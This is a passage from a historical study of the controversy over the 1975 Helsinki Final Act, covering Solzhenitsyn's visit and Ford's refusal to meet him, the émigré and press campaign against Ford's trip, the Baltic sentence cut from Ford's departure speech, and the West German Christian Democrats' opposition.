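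Solzhenitsyn also argued that Soviet leaders could not be trusted to keep an agreement. "What are the signatures of these people worth?" he asked. A small group made all decisions in secret, and without genuine elections, independent courts or a free press, nobody in the country could hold its leaders to a promise.

Solzhenitsyn called détente "as necessary as air", but he set three conditions for a true one. The Soviet government would have to give up the weapons it used against its own people as well as those it aimed at its neighbours. It would have to end its "ideological warfare" against the West. And public opinion, the press and a freely elected parliament would have to be able to control its actions. Without such control, he said, there was "absolutely no guarantee" that it would not break its word overnight.

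Taken literally, the last condition ruled out any agreement with the Soviet Union as it then existed. That was too strict for some subjects, such as the missile limits of 1972, because the United States could count Soviet launchers with its own satellites, without relying on a Soviet parliament. The condition was much more relevant to the third basket. Satellites couldn't show why an official had refused an exit visa or what happened in a psychiatric hospital, and Soviet citizens who reported such things risked prison.

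Solzhenitsyn then urged Americans to ignore Soviet leaders' constant objections to interference in their internal affairs: "Interfere more and more. Interfere as much as you can." Kissinger quotes these words in his memoirs, in a passage that *Helsinki Summit, July 20–August 8, 1975* reprints, and concludes that Solzhenitsyn was urging a crusade against communism even inside the Soviet Union.

In New York on 9 July, Solzhenitsyn objected to reports in some newspapers that he wanted the United States to liberate his country. He said he had always told his countrymen to rely on themselves and not to plead for Western help. He asked Americans to stop helping their rulers, which in practice meant ending credits and technology transfers and speaking up about prisoners.

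### What he said about the Conference

Solzhenitsyn discussed the Conference only briefly, near the end of his long Washington speech. He said the Soviets usually negotiated by conceding nothing for a long time and then giving way a little, and the West was so relieved that it hurried to sign. After two years of talks, he said, a few women from communist countries would be allowed to marry foreigners, and a few journalists would be able to travel a little more. He called this "one one-thousandth of what natural law should provide". He said repression in Eastern Europe had grown worse during those two years, yet the Austrian chancellor wanted to sign as quickly as possible. He argued that Western Europe would in effect be signing away the East.

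In New York, Solzhenitsyn compared the coming agreement to a mass grave in which the countries of Eastern Europe would be buried alive, and he asked Americans not to send shovels to the gravediggers.

His description of the third basket was unkind and incomplete, but fairly accurate. He left out the seventh principle, on human rights, and the review meeting planned for 1977. Unlike the Baltic American leaders in May, he did not examine the clauses on frontiers in either speech. His objection would have applied to almost any wording, because he thought Moscow would keep its gains and ignore its promises.

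### The replies

The columnist Joseph Kraft answered Solzhenitsyn in the *Washington Post* on 3 July. He agreed that American leaders had often let down their guard with Moscow, but he thought Solzhenitsyn, who regarded communism as a single evil, was asking the United States to give up its best weapon. Washington was playing China off against the Soviet Union, and could not do that if it treated them as one enemy.

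In an editorial the next day, the *Post* called the speech a deserved rebuke to people who wanted no morality in foreign policy. It also argued that Solzhenitsyn's mission was the moral renewal of Russia, while the first purpose of American policy was to prevent war and look after Americans. Adopting his mission, it said, would mean "a cost and peril beyond reckoning".

Kissinger made the nuclear argument himself in a speech in Minneapolis on 15 July. He said that both sides could now destroy civilised life, so they had no alternative to coexistence, and that keeping the peace was itself a moral duty. He told reporters the next day that the United States would face a considerable threat of military conflict if it adopted Solzhenitsyn's views as policy.

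Solzhenitsyn had already replied in New York. He predicted that there would be no nuclear war, because Moscow was getting what it wanted without one. He said it was breaking off one country after another, and that if its lead in weapons kept growing, it would one day be able to march into Western Europe while the Americans stood by.

Kissinger and Solzhenitsyn each left part of the other's argument unanswered. Kissinger's warning applied to a crusade, which Solzhenitsyn said he did not want. Ending credits and speaking up for prisoners would hardly have started a war, though Washington might well have lost some Soviet cooperation, as the collapse of the trade agreement in January had shown. But Solzhenitsyn's conditions for trusting Moscow might take generations to meet, and he had no answer for how to limit the two arsenals in the meantime.

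The *Courier-Journal*, a Kentucky newspaper, replied more mildly on 13 July. It expected "the slow work of conciliation and persuasion" to achieve more in the long run than belligerence. Hartman had expressed a similar hope to Congress in May. Neither side could prove its case at the time. Two years of negotiation had not visibly loosened Soviet control, but the Final Act had not yet been signed, so its effects were unknown.

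### The refusal, 20 June to 12 July

Meany had invited Ford to the banquet on 30 June. The State Department advised Ford to decline and to send nobody from the White House in his place. According to Snyder, the department was worried about offending Moscow, and about awkward questions because Solzhenitsyn had such a low opinion of American policy and of the allies.

Helms wanted Ford to meet Solzhenitsyn separately at the White House. His office and that of Strom Thurmond of South Carolina, another conservative Republican, had raised the idea by 20 June. In his letter of 23 June, Helms proposed that the meeting take place on 30 June, before the speech. On 26 June Russ Rourke, an assistant to Ford's counsellor Jack Marsh, noted that the National Security Council staff "would not recommend" it. The staff felt that a meeting would be something of an insult to the Soviet Union, as Solzhenitsyn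 was still "a burr under the Soviet saddle". Rourke passed on a polite refusal to the two senators' aides and told Marsh on 27 June he was confident there would be no political repercussions.

Helms telephoned on 30 June to protest. He said communists ran in and out of the White House every day and Solzhenitsyn deserved at least a three-minute visit. The American Spectator mentions a joint statement he and Thurmond issued on 2 July, urging Ford to see Solzhenitsyn before he left. Kissinger's memoirs begin the story with an approach on 2 July, but by then the White House had been dealing with the request for twelve days. Kissinger was on holiday in the Virgin Islands and writes that his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, knew his views and told him of the decision afterwards.

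Ford's press secretary, Ron Nessen, said on 1 July that the president had a crowded schedule. Reporters did not believe him, because Ford had found time for the footballer Pelé and several beauty queens. At the next day's briefing they pointed out that Solzhenitsyn would be in town all weekend. One reporter asked why Ford could entertain two Soviet generals on the 38th anniversary of a polar flight but not a Nobel laureate. In his speech, Solzhenitsyn had attacked the celebrations of that flight as a show to distract Americans from Stalin's executions in 1937 and from Vietnam in 1975.

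Nessen then gave another reason, saying that Ford liked "to have some substance in his meetings" and that it was not clear what he would gain from this one that he had not gained by reading the speech. The transcript is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Solzhenitsyn, Aleksandr* (1975). On 7 July, after Helms had attacked the refusal in the Senate, Nessen conceded that a meeting would have foreign policy implications and that the National Security Council had given advice, but he still blamed the schedule.

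Some of Ford's staff thought he was wrong to refuse the meeting. In *Solzhenitsyn* (1975), a memorandum of 8 July, Dick Cheney, deputy to the White House chief of staff Donald Rumsfeld, asked Rumsfeld to reopen the question. He wrote that détente meant only a lessening of tension, but that the government had promoted it to the public as something much broader. If Ford received Solzhenitsyn, Americans would see that he could sign agreements with Moscow without approving of its system. Cheney was also thinking of the Senate, which would have to ratify any new strategic arms treaty. Ford would need support from the conservatives most likely to oppose one. Cheney suggested that if Moscow's reaction was a concern, the White House could send Brezhnev a message explaining that the meeting was for domestic purposes.

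On 12 July, Max Friedersdorf, who managed Ford's relations with Congress, wrote to the president suggesting that he invite Solzhenitsyn together with two other exiles, the dancer Rudolf Nureyev and the cellist Mstislav Rostropovich, so that the occasion would look artistic rather than political. He doubted that conservatives would let the matter drop and said it was hurting Ford with liberals too. He also dismissed the diplomatic objection, writing that if détente could not survive a meeting with Solzhenitsyn, "it will fall on some other account" (*Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant (Friedersdorf) to President Ford*). Ford initialled the memorandum.

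The White House was already changing course. Ford went to a press conference in Chicago on 12 July ready to say that he would be happy to see Solzhenitsyn if the writer wished, but nobody asked. An official took several wire-service reporters aside and told them, and a few hours later Nessen announced it, according to the *Washington Star*. Ford's aides had disagreed about what he should say. Marsh and Cheney had sent an urgent cable opposing a draft that discussed Soviet relations alongside the offer, and Scowcroft would have preferred that Ford say nothing.

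### "The worst is over"

Kissinger still opposed a meeting. On 13 July he told the president he hoped Ford would not see Solzhenitsyn before seeing Brezhnev in Helsinki, and asked what "our guys" would say if Brezhnev entertained someone who was trying to overthrow Ford. Ford said Solzhenitsyn had been "pretty good on television". "I think the worst is over," he said. "We took a lot of flak."

He was wrong about that. On 15 July Nessen reported that the White House had received 478 pieces of mail against the refusal and none in favour. Solzhenitsyn was back in Washington the same day to address members of Congress. A list in Marsh's files names 25 senators who had invited guests to a reception for him, among them the liberals Hubert Humphrey and Jacob Javits as well as Helms and Henry Jackson. Ford had said only that Solzhenitsyn could come if he wished, and Helms pointed out that the president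 had still not sent an invitation.

On 18 July Ronald Reagan, the former governor of California and Ford's likely rival for the Republican nomination, criticized the refusal in his newspaper column. He wrote that some of Ford's foreign policy advisers were "so nervous about bruising the sensibilities of the Soviets" that they had persuaded him not to meet Solzhenitsyn, a man many considered the world's greatest living writer. Reagan did not mention that Ford had since said he was willing to meet him. Blaming the advisers let Reagan attack détente without yet attacking the leader of his own party.

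Solzhenitsyn ended the matter on 21 July with a short statement, a copy of which is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Presidential Handwriting, 7/21/1975* (1975). He noted that the White House had given contradictory explanations, including that Ford preferred substantive meetings to symbolic ones. He agreed that nobody needed a symbolic meeting. He said Ford was about to leave for Europe to sign "the betrayal of Eastern Europe" and "to acknowledge officially its slavery forever". He would have asked for a meeting himself if he had any hope of dissuading Ford from signing "this treaty", but he had none.

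The statement was his harshest judgement of the Final Act and his least accurate, since the document was not a treaty and did not fix any border forever. The mistake about its legal status was common, and Cheney had called it a "European Security Treaty" in his memorandum. The statement was easier to defend as a prediction of how Moscow would present the ceremony. The *New York Times* put the statement on its front page the next morning, four days before Ford's departure, as editorials and letters against the trip were multiplying.

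In August reporters asked whether the United States had promised Moscow not to exploit Solzhenitsyn's exile. The White House said it had searched its records of talks with Soviet officials and found no sign of such a promise. Thurmond's office tried again to arrange a visit in September 1976, suggesting a bill to grant Solzhenitsyn citizenship as the occasion. Ford said he would be glad to see him, but they never met while Ford was president.

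### What the refusal cost and what a meeting would have risked

The refusal gave Ford's opponents an example that anyone could understand. Most people would never read the Final Act's principles on frontiers, but they could see that the president had met a footballer but refused to meet Solzhenitsyn. On 11 July the columnist George Will wrote that détente had given Brezhnev "veto power over the appointments calendar" of the American president. The *Courier-Journal* thought Solzhenitsyn's politics dangerous but still called the refusal ill-advised, because it made his charges look true. A Yale professor of medicine, who described himself as one of the few Republicans there, wrote that Ford had undercut the people who defended him on campus.

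Snyder counts the affair among the most prominent causes of the growing criticism that summer. It is impossible to say how many votes Ford lost because of it. Reagan would probably have challenged him anyway, over détente in general and many other issues, but the quarrel lasted into 1976, when the Republican platform praised Solzhenitsyn.

The refusal also weakened the best argument for the Final Act, that it would help Americans raise human rights cases with Moscow. Meeting an exile who was already in Washington required no Soviet consent or negotiation, and the administration had avoided even that. Critics could reasonably doubt that it would press much more difficult cases later.

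A meeting carried some risk, because Ford was to discuss the stalled arms talks with Brezhnev at Helsinki and Kissinger did not want to begin with a quarrel. The historian David Tal treats Kissinger's reaction to the visit as a blatant example of his "frantic commitment" to the arms talks and détente. But Brezhnev had worked for years to get a summit in Helsinki and was unlikely to give it up over a courtesy call. On 11 July, Scowcroft himself had drafted a press answer for Ford which said that a meeting would not affect relations with Moscow. Such answers are meant to reassure, so the draft is weak evidence of what Scowcroft believed, but it does show that he thought the position could be defended in public.

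Jimmy Carter later held the kind of meeting Ford had refused, receiving the exiled dissident Vladimir Bukovsky at the White House on 1 March 1977. Soviet leaders were furious. They rejected Carter's arms proposals that month, but mainly because the proposals departed from the Vladivostok ceilings. Despite their anger, they wanted a strategic arms treaty and signed one with him in June 1979.

A meeting probably carried more risk for Ford at home. Solzhenitsyn would very likely have denounced the Final Act as he left the building, and Ford would have had to disown his guest's views or defend the Conference, which his administration had hardly done so far. Solzhenitsyn was also losing some admirers. Blake (1975) wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in October that their unease had grown into dismay as he lectured Americans on East-West relations. Ford could have avoided most of this by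 meeting him for a few minutes on 30 June, before the speech. By the time Ford said he was willing, a meeting would have looked like a retreat, and Solzhenitsyn had a reason to refuse.

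## July 1975: the campaign against the trip and the White House's answer

The negotiators in Geneva finished their work on 21 July, the day of Solzhenitsyn's statement. The same day, the *New York Times* wrote that the Conference "should not have happened". According to the historian Morgan, the newspaper also urged the government not to sign. Ford was due to leave for Europe on 26 July. In the days before, people who agreed on little else urged him not to go, and the White House had to defend a document that officials had spent two years playing down.

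James Naughton of the *Times* wrote from Washington on 25 July that the White House had expected people to see the Final Act as a modest, uncontroversial step and had suddenly found itself on the defensive. His article is among the clippings in a file of Ford's counsellor, Jack Marsh (1975). Two days earlier, the White House (1975) had briefed reporters on the trip but barred them from naming or directly quoting the officials who spoke, which made the briefing a poor way to answer a public campaign.

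### Who wanted Ford to stay at home

On 23 July ten émigré organisations sent Ford a joint message comparing his trip to the Yalta conference. Snyder lists the signatories, who spoke for Poles, Ukrainians, Slovaks, Hungarians, Albanians, Croats, Belarusians and the three Baltic peoples. Three of the ten were associations in Michigan, Ford's home state.

The protest had spread well beyond the Baltic communities that began it in the spring, and its aims had become harder to satisfy. Baltic Americans wanted the United States to restate its existing policy of not recognizing the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Hungarian and Polish émigrés objected mainly to communist governments and Soviet troops, so restating that policy could not meet their objections.

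Jewish organisations worried about what the Final Act would do to emigration from the Soviet Union. Unlike the Jackson-Vanik amendment, the third basket carried no penalties, so Moscow could go on refusing exit visas and face only criticism.

John Stang, commander-in-chief of the Veterans of Foreign Wars, sent Ford a telegram on 25 July complaining of a "gratuitous write-off of Eastern Europe". By "gratuitous" he meant that the United States was getting nothing in return. Many people had come to believe this about détente as a whole after the fall of Saigon and the failure to finish a new arms treaty. Snyder concludes that the Conference became a focal point for this wider discontent, which helps to explain why so many people without ties to Eastern Europe joined the campaign.

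Ford's two most prominent political critics both wanted to be president. Senator Henry Jackson, who was already running for the Democratic nomination, called the Final Act "one-sided" and said there were times when a president "ought to stay home". Ronald Reagan said, "I'm against it." He also accused Ford of putting an American stamp of approval on the enslavement of the captive nations, a charge he developed in the 1976 primaries. The historian Jussi Hanhimäki, whom Snyder quotes, thinks Jackson did more damage because he was fiercer and more articulate. Jackson had also written the best-known American law on Soviet emigration, so opponents could not easily accuse him of taking up the subject just for the campaign.

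George Ball, who had been Under Secretary of State for Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, belonged to neither the conservative movement nor an émigré lobby. He called the agreement "a defeat for the West". For Ball, it was one thing to accept that the West should not start a world war over Prague, but "quite another to drink toasts to the division of Europe" and to Germany's continued partition. This distinction was useful because a government can tolerate a situation without celebrating it. But Ball was objecting on Germany's behalf to a document that the West German government had helped to write and was about to sign.

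Some of the resistance in Congress arose because the administration had consulted members poorly and the Senate would not get a vote. White House staff spent the last week assuring members that the negotiators had dealt with their concerns.

### Editorials, letters and polls

The *Wall Street Journal* published the best-remembered attack on 23 July, under the headline "Jerry, Don't Go". It called the Conference "purely symbolic" and said that what it symbolised was Soviet hegemony over Eastern Europe. The *New York Times* said Ford was making "a misguided and empty trip". Yale Richmond, a retired American cultural diplomat, quotes both passages. The *Charlotte Observer* accused Ford of a serious misjudgement.

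According to Baudet, the *Times* argued at the time of the signing that the West had approved the partition of Europe and obtained nothing legally binding in return. It also objected to having heads of state sign the text when foreign ministers could have done so.

Critics complained both that the Final Act approved the partition and that it bound nobody, but these complaints do not fit together well. If the text was too weak to hold Moscow to its promises on visas, it was also too weak to commit Washington on frontiers. American negotiators had insisted on a weak text partly to avoid that commitment. The argument is stronger when it concerns timing, as it did in June, when the *Times* contrasted Moscow's immediate gain with the West's long wait.

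The *Times* was less convincing when it claimed in its 21 July editorial that the Soviet Union had obtained everything it had demanded. In a briefing memorandum for the summit, Kissinger listed several things Moscow had failed to get, including a legally binding text, a frozen map of Europe and a new security arrangement that would undermine NATO. He had an interest in making the list long, but the Final Act supports him on each point. He also admitted to Ford that the declarations would give the Soviets "some basis to claim" that Europe's frontiers had been confirmed. The memorandum is in *Helsinki Summit, July 20–August 8, 1975*.

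A few newspapers disagreed with the majority. On 23 July the *Los Angeles Times* reported a feeling "in some quarters" that the declaration was worthwhile because it set up a code of conduct that Moscow could not ignore "without being called to account". The *Chicago Sun-Times* wrote the same day that the critics were neglecting the reality of Europe thirty years after the war, and that it was an extraordinary achievement for the two camps to be able to cooperate at all.

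The idea of a code of conduct proved to be the most important argument for signing that anyone made that month. But it depended on someone being willing to hold Moscow to the code, and readers had little reason to expect that of the Ford administration after it had refused to see Solzhenitsyn.

Harold Russell, the State Department lawyer, wrote in 1976 that whatever Moscow might not have won in the Geneva talks, it had "almost totally recouped" thanks to American and Canadian journalists. He had a point, because every American editorial that said the West had ratified the borders supported the Soviet account of what the text meant. But Russell had worked on the text, and his own department had barely explained it.

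The White House mail was as one-sided as the editorial pages. Snyder reports a sample of 558 letters against the agreement and 32 in favour, about 17 to one, and her note suggests that the figures come from Ford's memoirs. The sample is weak evidence of what Americans as a whole believed, because people who are angry about a trip write to the president much more often than people who accept it, and the émigré organisations had been running letter-writing campaigns since the spring. It is better evidence of how strongly the opponents felt and how well they had organised. It also suggests that the Final Act had almost no organised supporters in the United States, which mattered to a president who would face voters in 1976.

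Opinion polls do not settle the question. Kline (2014) reports in *The Promises We Keep*, an honours thesis at the University of Michigan, that Ford's approval rating in Gallup polls fell immediately after the Conference. But an approval rating covers everything a president does, and that summer Americans faced high inflation and the worst unemployment since the 1930s. Ford also lost a House vote on military aid to Turkey on 24 July, and two days later the Senate voted to override his veto of a health bill. It is not clear that any pollster asked about the Final Act itself.

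### The meeting in the Cabinet Room, 25 July

Representative Edward Derwinski, who had arranged the Baltic visit in February, told the White House that Ford could defuse the Baltic issue with an unequivocal statement. Kissinger passed this advice to Ford. On 25 July, the day before he left, Ford received 16 leaders of ethnic organisations and seven members of the House, five of them Democrats. Kazys Bobelis represented the Lithuanian American Council, and other leaders represented Ukrainians, Poles, Hungarians, Czechs, Slovaks, Latvians, Estonians, Belarusians, Armenians and Germans. The guest list included no Jewish organisation.

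Ford read a prepared statement, later published as *Text of Remarks at a Meeting With Representatives of Americans of Eastern European Background* (1975). He said some critics feared that the Conference would put a seal of approval on the division of Europe. He said the Final Act was neither a treaty nor legally binding, and that the United States had never recognised the Soviet incorporation of the Baltic states "and is not doing so now". He pointed to its promise not to recognise conquests as legal, but warned that this would not change the map soon.

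Other critics thought the declarations were meaningless and would tempt the West to neglect its defences. Ford answered that Western countries were promising only what they already did, while the communist governments had publicly committed themselves to more freedom of movement for people and ideas. That commitment gave the world "a yardstick" for measuring their conduct, he said, and if it all failed, Europe would be no worse off. He had seen the *Journal*'s headline, and he preferred it to headlines all over Europe saying "United States Boycotts Peace Hopes".

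The remark about headlines contained his best argument. The other Western leaders were going, and an American absence would have hurt the alliance without preventing the ceremony. His claim that failure would do no harm was weaker. Most of his audience thought the ceremony itself would do harm, because it would give Moscow something to show Eastern Europeans.

The audience applauded, according to the official notes taken by Denis Clift of the National Security Council staff. Several guests then asked how people outside the room would hear what Ford had said. Mikulas Ferjencik of the Czechoslovak National Council wanted a short message telling people behind the Iron Curtain that America was not abandoning them. Ford thought his statement already did that. Frank Vodrazka of the Czechoslovak Society pointed out that it did not address those people, and Ford replied that his guests could quite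 properly interpret it that way. Paul Dargis of the Lithuanian American Alliance thanked Ford for the disclaimer on the Baltic states and asked whether he would repeat it at a press conference or in Finlandia Hall, where the leaders were to sign. Ford said he would consider it.

Andras Pogany, president of the Hungarian Freedom Fighters Association, was the most openly unhappy. He warned that the Soviets would use the Conference as propaganda and that Ford's fine statement would never get through the Iron Curtain. He said the trip was "a disappointment to us and we are Republicans".

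Aloysius Mazewski, president of the Polish National Alliance, brought a memorandum supporting, with reservations, Ford's attendance. He wanted Ford to issue a conditional statement on freedom of movement and self-determination for all peoples when he signed. He complained that the State Department was bending over backwards for the Russians, but he also said that the *New York Times* and the news magazines did not understand the document. He told Ford that his members were upset but recognised that "your not going would be a greater catastrophe".

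This is hard to reconcile with the position of the Polish American Congress, the umbrella organisation of Polish groups. Its name was on the message that invoked Yalta, and Snyder lists its president among those who wrote to Ford strongly opposing the Final Act. That president was Mazewski, who led both organisations. He may have softened his tone in front of Ford, or the Yalta message may have come from a local branch, since several of the other signatories were Michigan groups. But someone could also sincerely believe that the agreement was bad for Poland and that American absence from Helsinki would be worse.

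Representative Dan Rostenkowski of Illinois, who had attended a trade fair in Poland on Ford's behalf in June, encouraged him by reporting that officials and people in the street there were excited that the president was coming. Rostenkowski's hosts had gone out of their way to please him, so his report was weak evidence of Polish opinion, but it was a reminder that the émigrés did not necessarily speak for everyone in the countries they had left.

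Other guests raised specific issues. Joseph Lesawyer of the Ukrainian National Association asked Ford to raise the case of Valentyn Moroz, an imprisoned Ukrainian historian, and Brent Scowcroft said the president had already done so. Vodrazka asked for an appeal to Moscow to withdraw its troops from Czechoslovakia. Mazewski asked whether the Voice of America, a U.S. government broadcaster, would carry the day's statement. Ford said only that he "would think they could carry it".

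Near the end, Lev Dobriansky of the Ukrainian Congress Committee asked Ford to make a similar statement when he left from Andrews Air Force Base the next morning, and again in Bonn. Ford thanked him and moved on.

The meeting appeared to have worked. Daniel Flood, a veteran Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania, said he had not seen one like it in thirty years, and Bobelis told Ford, "we believe in you". Derwinski publicly called the president's decision to take part in the Conference "proper". The meeting "temporarily defused" these groups' criticism, according to a history of Polish American politics that Snyder cites. But she also cites Clift's later recollection that many of the Americans to whom Ford explained the agreement remained unconvinced.

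Kissinger had left early to take reporters' questions in the building next door. The White House's *Press Conference of Henry A. Kissinger* (1975) records that a reporter first asked how the Final Act would help people inside the Soviet sphere, naming Lithuania and Latvia. Kissinger answered that conditions there reflected a balance of forces that no document had created or would change. He thought easing tensions might improve people's lives. He did not mention the non-recognition policy, which Ford had just reaffirmed.

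When asked about criticism of the trip, Kissinger said that "one of the benefits of detente is that you can criticize detente". He thought people were tempted to want the benefits of both peace and looking tough. He may have been right about some politicians, but his answer was dismissive of people whose relatives lived under Soviet rule. Ford had just told such people in the Cabinet Room that he understood their anxiety.

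### The sentence Ford left out

That night the press office gave reporters the speech Ford was to deliver at Andrews, embargoed until six the next morning. The White House's *Text of Remarks by the President to Be Delivered Upon His Departure* (1975) said, as Dobriansky had asked, that Washington had never recognised the annexation of the Baltic states and was "not going to do so in Helsinki".

Ford began speaking at 8:18, according to the White House's *Remarks of the President Upon Departure From Andrews Air Force Base* (1975), and he did not say it. The State Department's *The Department of State Bulletin* (1975) prints the speech as he gave it. He also left out two other lines from the prepared text, one about protecting Western interests in Berlin and Germany and one about the Warsaw Pact's commitment to peaceful changes of frontiers. Where the prepared text supported the national independence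 of "the peoples of Eastern Europe", Ford spoke of "peoples everywhere".

Reporters asked about the changes late that night in Bonn. Ron Nessen, the press secretary, told them that Ford had put the draft "in his own words". One reporter replied that this was not true and listed the missing passages. Nessen said that some of the material repeated what Ford had told the ethnic leaders the day before. When another reporter asked whether Kissinger had played any part, Nessen joked, "I don't think he gets up that early." The exchange is in the White House's *News Conference #283* (1975).

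Nessen added that Ford had got up at about 5:15 to go over the text and had called the press office at 6:04 to find someone to retype it, but nobody was there. Broadcasters had been free to use the original text since 6:00.

Ford's speech cards make Nessen's explanation hard to accept. In the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *President's Departure Statement* (1975), the set that matches his speech jumps from card 6 to card 10. Cards 7 to 9 of an earlier set contain the passages on Berlin, frontiers and the Baltic states. Somebody had removed these passages, which Moscow would have disliked, and that is different from a speaker improvising.

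Kissinger is the most likely person to have asked for the cut. His biographer Walter Isaacson, whom Snyder cites, writes that Kissinger was furious when he saw the sentence in a draft, because he thought it would insult the Soviets. He reportedly warned Scowcroft and Robert Hartmann, one of Ford's aides, that "heads will roll". Isaacson's account, published in 1992, is second-hand, but a smaller change in the text is consistent with it. The draft had called the Conference "significant progress", and Ford called it "useful progress". Kissinger had told reporters at his press conference the day before that he would confine himself to those two words. Nessen's account and Isaacson's could both be true, since Ford may have made the changes himself at dawn after Kissinger had objected.

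European newspapers carried the story the next day. On 28 July Jackson declared that Ford must have been "either intimidated by Brezhnev or cajoled by Kissinger" into backing away from American principles. This was an overstatement, because the policy had not changed, and Ford had read the same assurance aloud three days earlier and released it to the press. But the White House had no good explanation of its own.

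On 29 July Marsh told Dick Cheney, who was travelling with the president, that Derwinski wanted Ford to consider a public statement on the Baltic states while he was still in Europe. Derwinski had said four days earlier that Ford's decision to go was proper, but the omission had caused repercussions among the ethnic groups. Alphonzo Bell, a Republican congressman from California, asked for a statement at the close of the Conference.

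Ford had already made up for one of the other omissions. On 27 July he told American and German soldiers at Kirchgöns, north of Frankfurt, that it was no accident that he now affirmed the American commitment to Berlin. West Germany was an ally whose government could complain, and Berlin was a settled subject between Washington and Moscow after the agreement of 1971. The Baltic states had no allied government to complain for them, and their status was not settled between Washington and Moscow.

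### Why the assurance worked only in the Cabinet Room

The Baltic leaders at the meeting had been asking for months for an explicit presidential statement on non-recognition. They knew exactly how much it mattered, and on 25 July they got it. But newspaper readers who thought of Helsinki as a second Yalta saw an American president about to sign a document with Brezhnev in front of the world's cameras. They had little interest in the legal status of a policy from 1940, and a disclaimer about the Baltic states did not change their view.

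The ethnic leaders were also responding to being invited. Flood, Rostenkowski and Dobriansky praised the meeting itself, and Ford believed that no president had met such a group before. In February his staff had tried to keep a visit by Baltic Americans out of the news, and in June he had refused to see Solzhenitsyn. Now he had 16 leaders at his table, with photographers present, and took their questions for half an hour, which was attention that people who only read about the meeting in the newspaper did not get.

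Even the guests at the meeting gave Ford only conditional approval. They wanted him to repeat the assurance at Andrews, in Bonn, in Helsinki and on the radio, where Soviet officials and Eastern Europeans would hear it. They had good reason to insist, because the non-recognition policy depended on repetition, as Algimantas Gureckas had warned Congress that spring. Ford had his first chance to repeat the assurance less than a day after the meeting, and reporters could see from the two texts that he had not done so.

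Leaving the sentence out of the draft from the start would have done less harm. Ford had already stated the policy on Friday, so few people would have noticed if he had not repeated it on Saturday morning. Once reporters had both versions, the missing words looked like a concession to Brezhnev and seemed to confirm what critics had been saying about the Conference since March. The omission also made the quarrel understandable to Americans who had taken no interest in the Baltic states.

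### Ford's speech in Helsinki

Ford addressed the Conference on the morning of 1 August, a few hours before the signing, as the 26th of 35 speakers. Kissinger had warned him in the summit memorandum that the setting would favour the Soviet Union, whose message was simply "that peace has arrived". The West had the harder task of explaining that the achievements were modest, that their value would only become clear later, and that it still needed a strong defence.

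Ford had asked his speechwriters to emphasise hope and, against Kissinger's advice, to strengthen the language. He talked about the family ties between Americans and Europeans and about Europe's chance to leave its divisions behind. He said history would judge the Conference "not by the promises we make, but by the promises we keep".

This was a better answer to the critics than anything the administration had produced in Washington. Ford accepted their main point, that Soviet signatures proved nothing, and made the Soviet record after Helsinki the measure of success. His words also committed the United States to tracking that record and objecting in public when Moscow broke its word. Dargis had asked him to use the speech to repeat the sentence about the Baltic states, but he does not appear to have done so.

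The *Los Angeles Times* called the address "probably Mr. Ford's most impressive speech". The *Manchester Union Leader*, a very conservative New Hampshire paper, accused Ford and Kissinger of approving the permanent enslavement of millions. A columnist in the *Chicago Daily News* wrote that fifty years of experience showed the Soviets had no intention of honouring any substantive part of the declaration. Both attacks appeared on the day Ford spoke, so their writers had probably made up their minds before they could read the speech. Snyder nonetheless treats them as signs that opinion had hardened too far for one speech to change it.

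A week later the Associated Press reported that Ford had overruled Kissinger to toughen the speech. The report might have helped Ford in July, when Jackson was accusing him of doing as Kissinger told him. Ford had returned on 4 August and said the trip had strengthened American support for liberty and peace in Eastern Europe. Two days later, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* compared the Final Act with the Kellogg Pact, the failed agreement of the 1920s that Bobelis had cited to Congress in the spring.

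## Opposition in West Germany, Britain and other Western countries

On 25 July 1975, members of the West German parliament, the Bundestag, interrupted their summer holidays to debate the Final Act. The Christian Democratic Union and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (together the CDU/CSU), had introduced a motion asking Chancellor Helmut Schmidt not to sign. The historian Schaefer calls this Europe's most visible opposition to the Conference. The two parties represented about 45 percent of West German voters and won nearly 49 percent in the 1976 election. In the US Congress, by contrast, neither party ever called a vote on whether Ford should sign.

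### The Christian Democrats' case

The CDU/CSU had led every West German government until 1969 and had then opposed the eastern treaties negotiated by Schmidt's Social Democrats and their coalition partner, the small liberal Free Democratic Party. It was less hostile to the Conference at first. On 17 October 1974 it obtained a first debate on the subject by putting formal questions to the government, as the Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1974) records. Its main speaker, Werner Marx, called the Conference a chance to win more freedom for people in the East. If that proved impossible, he said, the participants should end it quickly and without a solemn signature.

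Marx opened for the opposition again in July. According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Stenographischer Bericht, 183. Sitzung* (1975), he conceded that the text was not a treaty but found little comfort in that. In 1970 the government had described some points agreed in Moscow as mere declarations of intent, and they soon became the German-Soviet treaty.

Marx's chief worry was German unity, which the West German constitution committed every government to seek. He expected Moscow to treat any talk of reunification as an "assault" on frontiers, which the third principle forbade. He said that the Russian word for "assault" could be applied much more broadly than its German, English or French equivalents. The day before, the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* had used it for policies that Moscow merely disliked.

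He was glad to have the peaceful change clause but thought it stated the obvious. The negotiators had also failed to tie it to self-determination. People in East Germany could not vote freely, so any agreement to change the frontier would have to come from the communist government. Marx said the Soviets saw only one form of unity left, a confederation of the two existing states, which East Germany's leader Walter Ulbricht had proposed in the 1950s. Karl Carstens, who led the CDU/CSU in parliament, wanted the document to state explicitly the German claim to unity through free self-determination.

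Berlin was the second subject. The western half of the city lay inside East Germany, and Moscow disputed Bonn's right to represent it abroad. Marx noted that Czechoslovakia had recently refused a visa to a member of the Bundestag because he represented Berlin, and that several finished agreements between Bonn and Moscow remained unsigned because the Soviet side would not let them apply there. During the Geneva talks, the Soviet Union had also declared in a note that the four powers' joint responsibility for the whole city had lapsed decades earlier.

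The opposition was harshest about the third basket, which Marx called a "supermarket of dummies", meaning empty display packets. He said West Germany's treaty with Czechoslovakia already promised "benevolent" treatment of requests to travel or join relatives, yet far fewer Germans had been allowed to leave since. Richard Stücklen of the Christian Social Union read out the provision that lets people resubmit a rejected application at reasonable intervals, and said they could go on doing that for ever. He thought Moscow treated Western concessions as irrevocable and its own as optional.

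Marx's best evidence was a Radio Moscow broadcast from two days earlier. The station had divided the document into a "core", "guidelines" on economic cooperation, and mere "formulas" on culture, information and human contacts, and said the formulas did not affect any state's internal order. Baltic Americans had predicted this kind of selective reading in the spring.

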